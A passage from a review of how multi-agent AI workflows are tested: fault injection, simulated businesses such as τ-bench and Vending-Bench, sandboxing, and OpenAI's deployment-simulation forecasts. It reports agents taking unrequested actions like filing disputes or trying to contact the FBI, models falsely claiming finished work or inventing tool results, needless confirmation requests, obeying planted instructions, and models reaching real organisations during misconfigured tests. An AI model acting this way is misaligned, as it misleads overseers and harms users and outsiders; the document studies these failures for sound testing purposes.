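Zhou and colleagues studied messages between agents on 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software engineering and office work. In the basic *sequential* workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, which gathers evidence with tools and sends it to a verifier. A decision agent then makes the final decision. A *hierarchical* workflow replaces the planner, verifier and decision agent with one supervisor. A *flat* workflow keeps the sequence but also sends the worker's evidence directly to the decision agent.

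The researchers ran every task under seven conditions, one without a fault and six with different faults. They repeated each condition three times for each of three models in each workflow, making 18,900 runs in all. The fault reached its target in 15,882 of the 16,200 runs that were meant to have one. Of those 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed, including runs of tasks that the agents also failed without a fault. When the matching run without a fault succeeded, adding the fault led to failure about 97% of the time in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, and between 37% and 62% of the time in the flat one, depending on the model.

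The damage depended heavily on where in the workflow a message was lost. In the administration tasks, the sequential workflow with DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 72.2% of runs after losing the result of a tool call, but in none after losing the worker's finished evidence. In the traces, a worker that was still browsing could come across the missing information again. Of 110 runs that lost a tool result in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that didn't receive one all failed. The worker had stopped browsing by the time it handed over its evidence, so nothing could replace that message if it was lost.

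The worst kind of fault also varied with the task. In the flat workflow, altering a fact in the evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Removing part of the evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software runs to fail. A company therefore can't safely rely on a ranking of faults by danger from a different line of work.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the evidence was missing and 26.3% when a fact had been altered. But no failure was silent when the whole evidence message failed to arrive or missed its deadline.

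The second path in the flat workflow prevented many failures, but few of the silent ones, which nobody notices at the time. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow. Among runs with complete records, 16.6% ended in silent failure in the flat workflow, close to the 17.6% in the sequential one. Because other failures fell much more, silent failures made up 51.6% of all failures in those flat runs, compared with 18.6% in the sequential runs.

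The experiment's design probably exaggerates the benefit of the second path. That path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so faults at the evidence handoff could not affect it. In a business, both copies might come from the same faulty database. The scoring also counted a correct answer as a failure on some tasks unless the expected evidence had reached the final agents. In one forum task, the answer was right but the run failed because three evidence fields were missing. A sequential workflow could hardly pass under that rule once it lost its only evidence message.

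In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and suppresses duplicates. The other checks the evidence for gaps and inconsistencies, and fetches it again if necessary. Of 106 failures without protection, resending and duplicate suppression fixed 67.9% and evidence checks fixed the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap, so a workflow needs both. Checking the evidence only helped if the workflow could still get a sound copy. The two protections together rescued all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when it also affected the replacement.

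The same tests show why traces are worth comparing even when nothing appears to have gone wrong. In one set of faulty runs, the flat workflow completed every task, but an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of the runs. The direct path happened to keep the result correct each time. A tester who checked only outcomes would have missed this weakness, which could cause failures once both paths carried the same error.

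### Broken tools and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues took their faults from communication standards and earlier research. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based theirs on problems developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the threads, and 13,824 described a failure clearly enough to be used in setting the proportion of each type of fault. About 71% of these failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or unusable results without an error message, and 10% were late or missing responses. More than nine in ten were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing until someone repaired it.

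The researchers' program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools and introduces faults in these proportions. They gave 25 tasks to two models in three agent frameworks, with three repetitions. Each combination ran without the program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. The pass-through runs tested whether the program itself disturbed the agents. There were 1,350 runs in all, 450 of them with faults.

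Faults reduced the average score for task completion, which a language model judged, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of the faulty runs, so an operator who monitored only whether they finished would have seen little wrong.

Part of the fall was unavoidable, because no agent can get data from a tool that never works. The best response may be to report that the task is impossible, but the judge did not always reward such caution. In one run, an agent with a unit-conversion task did all the conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The answer may have been fine for unit conversion, but answering from memory would be dangerous if the task involved an account balance.

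A larger model did not help in this experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller gpt-oss-20B, and it finished 91.1% of faulty runs, while the smaller model finished 95.6%. About half of that gap was present without faults. Iannillo and colleagues caution that their data can't rule out a modest effect of size in either direction. Both models belong to one family and ran with a short context window, which may have handicapped the larger model because it wrote more. The result is a good reason to test a new model's fault tolerance instead of assuming it, but it's weak evidence about models in general.

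In MAS-FIRE, using a stronger model helped with some faults and hurt with others. Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, running each system on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score takes the tasks a system solves without a fault and measures the share it still solves when a fault is injected. When they planted invented facts in MetaGPT, a system that writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, the score was 45.3% with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 more often compared its input with the original task and detected the discrepancy.

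The result was the opposite in Table-Critic, where one agent answers questions about tables and another judges the answers. The researchers changed the judge's instructions to make it trust every answer, and then planted errors in the reasoning. The score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answer. A badly written instruction that did no harm before may therefore start to do harm after an upgrade to a model that follows instructions more closely.

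*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims more generally that larger models correct one another less, because their explanations are more persuasive. The MAS-FIRE results don't support a claim that broad, since GPT-5 was better at rejecting invented facts.

Jia and colleagues also conclude that the structure of a system matters as much as the model. For example, when they removed essential information, MetaGPT, whose agents share a pool of messages, kept over 90% of its successes, while Camel, in which two agents talk in turn, kept about 67%. But MetaGPT wrote code and Camel shopped online, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the task.

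Each system also attempted each task only once per condition. If a system solves any given task 70% of the time, then even without a fault it would solve only about 70% of its first-attempt successes on a second attempt. A fault that had no effect would therefore give a robustness score of about 70%. Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks in clean runs, so some of its apparent fragility may come from this kind of chance variation. Chance variation is a much weaker explanation for a gap as large as the one between 6.3% and 70.6%.

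### Whether errors grow or shrink

These experiments show that an error can survive several handoffs, but researchers disagree about whether errors tend to grow with each one. In *Hallucination Cascade*, 500 chains of agents answered questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first agent's text to 0.272 in the last agent's. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

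*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, in 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation. They report that agents amplify errors 17.2 times when they work independently and 4.4 times when a central agent coordinates them.

The figure of 17.2 measures the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, which Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated from the text in the traces. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong results, which would be impossible because single agents failed 53% of the tasks on average. Even where single agents rarely fail, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that splitting a task among n independent agents can multiply the chance of failure by at most n, and the systems here had no more than four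 agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues also calculated that the multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent agents, for example, failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

"Amplification" has a different meaning in almost every study:

| Study | Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination Cascade* | 0.64 | Last agent's score for unsupported claims, divided by the first agent's |
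| Kim, Gu and colleagues, task level | 1.1–1.3 | Failure rate of several agents, divided by that of one agent |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues, trace level | 4.4–17.2 | Extra computing work from coordination failures, where a single agent counts as 1 |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | 59.2 | Extra running time, divided by the injected delay |

The falling score in *Hallucination Cascade* is an average over all the claims in a text, so it could have fallen even if no false claims disappeared. If a first agent makes ten claims, four of them false, and a later agent adds five true ones, the share of false claims falls from 40% to 27% even though all four remain. The agents may instead have deleted doubtful claims along with some correct ones, which would fit the small loss of accuracy. Errors may also have become harder to recognise, as they did when wrong figures in Singh and Pawar's study turned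 into narrative. For a business, the number of false claims that someone acts on matters more than the average.

The results also differ partly because the workflows were structured differently. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers and was asked to improve them, which is close to repeated proofreading. The independent agents in the other study never saw one another's work, and a program joined their answers without comparing them, so no agent could correct another's mistake. Most business processes differ from both. A procurement agent, for example, turns the forecast into purchase orders rather than revising it, and may not have access to the original document.

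The type of task also matters, even within one study. When Kim, Gu and colleagues gave a financial analysis to centrally coordinated agents, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, cutting the failure rate by more than 40%. The agents could investigate regulation, company filings and operations separately and then combine the results. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents reduced success from 56.8% to 17.0%, nearly doubling the failure rate.

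Whether errors grow therefore depends on the workflow. They are more likely to shrink if later agents have the source and are assigned to check against it, and more likely to grow if each agent builds on the previous result, as is almost always the case with order forms and invoices.

### Working backwards from a failed trace

In fault injection, testers introduce a known error and trace its effects. After a real failure, they know the outcome but have to find the error that started it, in a trace that may run to hundreds of steps.

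A list of the ways such systems fail can help. The best known is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: problems in the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems in verifying the result. If nobody told the procurement agent what to do about unusual orders, the problem was in the specification. In the power grid example, the two agents that understood "stable" differently were misaligned. If no agent compared the factory's final schedule with past sales, verification was missing.

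Other researchers have classified failures at the handoff itself. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), AgentAsk distinguishes gaps in the data, references that drift in meaning, corrupted signals, and tasks beyond the receiving agent's abilities. Knowing the type of failure can help developers choose what kind of repair to make, but it doesn't show them where to make it.

The Who&When benchmark, also from 2025, contains records of failed runs. The task is to identify the agent and the step that decided each failure. Identifying the step is more useful for a repair than identifying the agent, because an agent may take dozens of steps in one run. It is also harder, because a wrong result can look normal for a long time after the decisive step.

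There may be no single correct answer to which step caused a failure. In the supply chain example, the forecasting agent misread the chart, but the procurement agent then ordered ten times the usual amount without asking anyone. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss. An analyst looking for the seed error should name the misread chart, while a manager who wants a safeguard against all bad forecasts may care more about the unchecked order. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per failure can't capture this difference.

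Testers can check a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning the rest of the workflow. Here, too, they need several runs with and without the correction, because the workflow might succeed on a second attempt anyway. If it succeeds in nine of ten runs with the correction and three of ten without it, the step was probably important.

Fault injection can also supply failures whose cause is known in advance. Seyedghorban and colleagues describe two projects that do this. AEGIS plants errors in successful runs, while AgenTracer combines planted errors with replays in which one step is changed. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 runs from five systems, with ten types of fault and some fault-free runs for comparison. The researchers removed every marker of the fault from the traces and kept each fault's type and location separately as the answer key.

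Companies can build the same kind of test from their own workflows by planting, say, 50 errors, giving the traces to whoever investigates failures, and counting how often that person or program finds the step where the error was planted. The success rate will probably be higher than it would be for real failures, because a planted error has one cause in one place, while a real failure may combine a vague instruction, a bad scan and a missing check.

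### The choice of faults

The results of fault injection depend on which faults the experimenters chose, because the method doesn't measure how often each fault occurs. In MAS-FIRE, MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated or misdirected, and none when an agent was told to trust another blindly. The same system would keep an average of about 47% in a test with one message fault and one instruction fault, but about 70% in a test with three message faults and one instruction fault.

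MCP-Injector's faults are less arbitrary because their proportions come from reported problems. But developers are more likely to report failures they can reproduce, so permanent faults are probably overrepresented. Temporary and intermittent faults made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the experiment, too few to draw any conclusion about them. The proportions also don't measure how often a tool fails in normal use, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday reliability.

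A taxonomy can at least expose obvious omissions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes using MAST as a checklist, so that testers inject at least one fault of each type. *FLARE* (2026) instead searches for failures automatically with coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and favours those that trigger behaviour earlier tests didn't reach. This can find failures that nobody thought to plant, but *FLARE* notes that no one has yet defined the full range of a multi-agent system's behaviour, so testers can't know how much of it they have covered.

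Neither method can show how often each fault occurs in practice. MetaGPT's score of zero hardly matters if the company's developers make the blind trust mistake once in ten years, but it may be the most important result in the test if they rewrite the agents' instructions every week.

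## Simulated workplaces and markets

In a closed-loop simulation of the complete workflow, each order changes the stock and bank balance that the agents base their next decisions on. The simulation can therefore show which errors the agents would make on their own and how those errors would affect the business weeks later, whereas planting an error shows only how far that error spreads.

### The parts of a simulation

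In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues name four things that a simulation of a multi-agent system has to contain. For the manufacturer with the misread chart, they might look like this:

| Part | What it does | In the supply chain example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Responds to the agents' actions and changes over time | Suppliers, stock, factory capacity, bank balance |
| Agents | Do the work, using the real models, instructions, tools and memory | Forecasting, procurement, planning and logistics agents |
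| Infrastructure | Carries messages and stores records | Message system, order database, shared files |
| Controls | Limit and monitor what the agents do | Spending limits, human approval, alarms for unusual orders |

The environment can run on fixed rules ("a delivery takes four days"), a predictive model, or a language model that makes up what happens next. Rules are easy to check, but they produce only events that somebody thought of. A language model can answer an unexpected email, but it might confirm an order on Monday and deny it on Tuesday. It can also simulate the tools, though its responses may differ from those of the real software.

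Testers should configure the agents exactly as the company will deploy them. A small change to one agent can greatly change how the group behaves, so Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as effectively a different agent. Suppose the procurement agent will have forty tools once deployed, but the testers give it only the five their scenario needs. The agent then has far fewer chances to pick the wrong tool, and the simulation will miss most of the errors that follow from a wrong choice. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the outcome depends on the wording.

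The controls need the same care. If a human buyer has to approve every order above $50,000, testers who leave out this step will see cascades that the buyer would have stopped. But they will miss cascades that a busy person would let through if their simulated buyer catches every bad order. They could instead run the workflow separately with buyers who overlook 0%, 20% and 50% of bad orders, and compare the losses.

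Testers have to record the state of the environment as well as the agents' messages and tool calls. Stock levels and balances show when the first wrong record appeared, which may be long before any agent mentions a problem. An agent's explanation of its actions is less reliable, because the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced the action.

### What testers can vary

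Testers can adjust everything in the table. Reid and colleagues suggest increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points, cutting communication, making tools fail, and adding a malfunctioning agent. Testers can also give one agent information that another lacks, or impose a deadline so that agents compete for the same resource.

A simulation's running time determines which errors can appear, though it is easy to overlook. If materials take five days to arrive, a three-day simulation never includes a delivery, so it can't show what happens when one is late. The manufacturer's freight contracts caused losses only when the trucks arrived for goods that didn't exist, perhaps two months after the agent misread the chart. A simulation should therefore run at least long enough for the slowest consequence of an early decision to appear.

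Testing every combination of settings soon becomes unmanageable. With five settings of three values each, there are 243 combinations, and repeating each one twenty times takes 4,860 runs. Changing one setting at a time is more practical, followed by a few combinations that the company has reason to fear, such as a supplier outage during a peak in demand.

### τ-bench: a customer, an agent and a database

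The best-known simulation of customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the business's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but would settle for either the return or the exchange, whichever saves more money.

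Each instruction is written so that only one final state of the database is correct. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that state and checks whether the agent told the customer the necessary facts. The agent can use any wording. This scoring is fast and objective, but it misses some violations. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a refund without first getting the customer's confirmation. Testers who care about such steps have to read the traces.

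One task shows how a reasonable-looking step can block a later one. A customer wants to exchange two items, but the policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to include both items in a single tool call. In the published run, the agent exchanged the first item alone. The customer, who didn't know the rule, agreed, and the tool reported success. The second exchange was then impossible. A test that ended after the first exchange would have shown a satisfied customer and a valid database entry.

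Errors can also spread through the customer. Yao and colleagues found that an agent sometimes gave a wrong price, which might lead the customer to cancel or exchange something. The customer's request is sincere but based on the agent's error, and the agent does exactly what the customer asks. A replay would miss this path, because the recorded customer had heard the right price.

### Counting only repeated success

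A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula asks what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes.

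Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds eight times. Pass^4 is the chance that four attempts chosen from the ten all succeed. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%, although the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The older measure *pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here, pass@4 would be 100%, because any group of four attempts includes a success. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but a bank customer gets only one attempt.

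Pass^k also depends on how failures are spread over the tasks:

| Agent | Successes on task A | Successes on task B | Pass^1 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 67% |
| Second | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% |

In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop's tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it succeeded at some tasks nearly every time, and testers could look for the cause of failure in the rest. The researchers had set the agent's model to vary its answers as little as possible and the customer's model to vary its answers freely, so much of the inconsistency probably started with small differences in how the customer worded the request.

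Newer models still have this weakness on harder tasks. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use several tools in succession to change records in software products, with three attempts per task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks but all three times on only 58.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%. Each model got at least a quarter of the tasks right on some attempts and wrong on others, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent can do such a task reliably.

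Pass^k measures reliability under ordinary conditions. As *ReliabilityBench* points out, τ-bench doesn't inject faults, so an agent with a high pass^k can still respond poorly to a broken tool.

### Harder versions of the same test

τ-bench has had two major successors. In the telecoms domain of τ²-bench, Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the customer tools as well, so that both sides act on a shared system. Success fell significantly when the agent had to guide the customer through some of the steps instead of taking all of them itself. Each instruction to the customer is another handoff, and the agent may not see whether the customer carried it out correctly.

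The third version, from March 2026, includes a simulated bank, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The agent has to find the rules in 698 internal documents, and many of its tools are mentioned only there. The average task needs information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The simulated customer partly follows a script that depends on what the agent does. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

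Two kinds of failure in the bank are good examples of propagation:

- A customer asks the agent to dispute a transaction and also to raise a credit limit. Bank policy automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them, so the first action, correct in itself, blocked the second.
- An agent files a dispute, and the system reports that it is under review. Later, the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents applied the credits without checking, although the true status was in their own trace.

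According to Shi and colleagues, about 5% of failures involved the order of actions and about 4% involved too much trust in the customer. Inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions (23%) and mistakes about how products affect one another (14.5%) were more common. Language models wrote and grouped the explanations for these failures, so the percentages are rough.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update on the bank test, describes agents that do everything the customer asked and then, without permission, add something meant to be helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card. In this bank, an unrequested dispute would block the customer's next application for a higher credit limit. The dispute might look harmless in a test that ended before that application.

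Scores in the simulated bank have risen quickly but remain low. At launch, the best result was 25.5% for GPT-5.2, and no configuration exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. Giving the agents exactly the documents they needed raised the best pass^1 only to 39.7%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Part of the rise may come from differences between its test setup and Sierra's. On the older shop, airline and telecoms tasks, leading models regularly exceed 80%. A company that tested its agent only on those simpler tasks could badly overestimate how well the agent would handle a large rulebook.

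The third version also simulates phone calls, with accents, street noise and dropped audio. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* identifies authentication as the main bottleneck. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't find the account, and every later step fails. The customer notices this initial error at once. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for agents that communicate in text.

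A failed run isn't always the agent's fault. Of 40 failures that Yao and colleagues examined, four came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, and the 2026 release corrected further tasks in which the expected action was wrong. In the bank, annotators found a serious error by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations. But a simulated customer can follow the script and still be unrealistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) that simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones.

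### Vending-Bench: a business that runs for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests what happens when an agent has to keep a simple business going for months. The agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine.

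A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the day of the week, the weather and the variety of goods. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and goods arrive a few days after the order. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock.

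The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But the worst of its five runs ended with $476, less than it started with. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

1. The agent ordered goods and concluded that they had arrived when they were still on their way. This was the seed error.
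2. It told the second agent to fill the machine. There was nothing to fill it with, so the instruction produced errors.
3. The agent also misremembered a rule. It assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee.
4. It treated the restocking errors as a system failure and searched for emergency contacts. It then wrote to an "Executive Team" that did not exist.
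5. At message 245 of 1,076, it announced that the business was closing.
6. The simulation went on charging $2 a day, because the business had never closed. The agent could not reconcile the charge with the closure and tried to contact the FBI.

The first mistake was minor compared with the damage that followed. The agent only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery and try again. There was no emergency, since even $100 in cash would have paid the fee for fifty days. But each false conclusion made the next one more plausible. Once the agent had "closed" the business, a routine charge looked like evidence of wrongdoing. More than three quarters of the run's messages came after the closing notice.

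Tests of single tasks would probably have missed this chain. A test of ordering ends when the agent sends a correct order, and a test of restocking begins with the goods already in storage. The seed error arose in the days between, when the agent had to remember that a delivery was still due. Rerunning the following weeks with a reminder of the delivery date would test whether the seed error caused the later ones.

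Every model in the study had runs that derailed, and the models rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which a model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone may not prevent them. These models are now old, and current ones may well handle deliveries correctly. The run is more useful as an example of what to look for than as an estimate of how often such failures happen.

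Even in the most profitable run, the agent kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. The score counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, so the excess hardly affected the result. In a real business, those goods could tie up cash or pass their expiry dates. Testers who rank runs by final score and read only the worst traces will miss silent failures like this one.

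Long simulations are also slow to run. Each run took five to ten hours, and the researchers did only five per model. Even if all five had gone well, the true rate of derailed runs could have been as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### Whole companies and markets

Vending-Bench 2, from late 2025, simulates a full year, and its Arena version has several agents running competing machines, according to *AutoVend* (2026). *AutoVend* also lists a series of tests published in 2026. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, while Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate an online shop. E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores that share a warehouse, so one store's excessive order could take up space that another needs.

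*AutoVend* notes that final profits reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some newer tests record more. Business Arena, a simulated cross-border shop, attributes gains and losses to particular actions. This is more useful than the profit figure for tracing a cascade of errors, though dividing a loss among several actions can be as debatable as naming one decisive step.

Other simulations reproduce office work instead of a shop. ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym covers workflows in eight areas of business and, according to Artificial Analysis, grades agents on the final state of the databases. AutomationBench simulates the online software that companies use and scores the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a rule. Both are closer to an ordinary company's processes than running a vending machine is. But neither contains a particular company's documents,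 approval limits and habits, so a good score doesn't replace simulating that company's workflow.

In a market, errors can also spread between agents that belong to different owners. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation released in 2025, many buying agents search for goods and services, and many selling agents make them offers. The researchers found that buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast seller could beat a better one.

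A purchasing agent's small bias towards sellers who answer quickly is hard to see in any single purchase, because the buyer gets something acceptable, the payment goes through, and both agents report success. Across hundreds of agents, the bias moves business to those sellers and gives others a reason to compete on speed instead of quality. Testers would notice this only by comparing the whole market's results with the best available matches. It can happen without any agent passing on a false statement, so a search for planted or invented facts would find nothing. A company whose purchasing agent will deal with outside sellers should therefore simulate many sellers at once and vary the order in which their offers arrive.

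### Keeping the test away from the outside world

The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI was using simulated email. With a real account, it could have sent a false report to the authorities and alarming messages to suppliers. It had not been instructed to do any of this. Testers can't list in advance every action an agent might take after an error, so they have to prevent all of its actions from reaching anyone outside the simulation.

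Reid and colleagues make full isolation part of the sandbox stage. This conflicts with the advice to configure agents exactly as the company will deploy them, because deployed agents have real passwords, payment details and connections to other companies. The usual compromise is to keep the agents' instructions and tools the same but connect every tool to a copy of the system it would normally use. For example, the payment tool accepts the same input and returns the same kind of receipt, but moves no money. The passwords work only inside the test.

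Vending-Bench let its agent search the live web, which made the agent's research into products and wholesalers more realistic. Reading the web is less dangerous than writing to it, but many websites let visitors submit forms, create accounts or place orders, so a search tool that returns only text is safer than an open browser.

A mistake in the test setup can remove these protections without anyone noticing. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A test environment can therefore harm people outside the test. Before the first run, someone other than the person who built the environment should try to reach an outside address from inside it, using every tool the agents will have. They should repeat the check after each change to the setup, since a new tool may add a new connection.

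## Replaying past work and running in shadow

A simulated workplace contains only the kinds of customers and documents its builders thought to include. In a replay, testers take customers' requests and documents from the company's records, so odd requests and bad scans turn up about as often as they did in real work. The most fully reported example is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the method on ChatGPT conversations and compares the forecasts with what happened later.

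### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The testers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In each conversation, they pick one message from the user and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model, which is not yet public, writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
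4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the way they measure each one. In this study, the measurement was a fixed set of instructions to a grading model. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the testers apply the same measurement to real conversations with the new model.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both rates can still be wrong. If the grader misses a third of all lies in both samples, the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are too low.

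The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Several of the 20 categories are violations of content rules, such as hateful or sexual text. Others are typical seed errors. A model may claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, or invent the result of a tool call, and the next agent in a workflow would probably take either statement as fact. After GPT-5.4's release, the grader found false claims of finished work in 259 of every 100,000 responses and invented tool results in 207. But the researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so these rates may be quite different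 in an AI-operated workflow.

### How close the forecasts came

A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
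| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is a success because the replay predicted that a serious fault would become three times as common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts for the three newer models. With that error, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

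Williams and colleagues also tested whether the replay could predict the direction of a change. They compared it with a test OpenAI already used for release decisions, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the content violations that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the older test for 7 (54%). Across all categories with changes that large, the replay was right 84% of the time.

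The older test did slightly better than this comparison suggests. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no unsafe responses from either model and so predicted no direction. Excluding those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the older test in 7 of 10.

Choosing cases by the size of the actual change also has a drawback, because a manager deciding before release whether to believe a forecast can't know that size. The published figures for content violations give a rough idea of how reliable the forecasts are. The replay forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. The direction was right in ten of those cases, and in seven the actual change was also at least 1.5-fold.

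In the main preregistered test, the forecasts did not beat simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change is hard to beat when rates barely move, but it gives no warning of problems, so the replay is more useful for warning of problems than for estimating rates precisely.

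The way the forecasts were revised and scored also calls for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered a first set in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set in April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. The revised forecasts at first seemed slightly more accurate than "no change", though the difference was not statistically significant. That advantage disappeared when the researchers found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made "no change" look inaccurate.

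### The calculator

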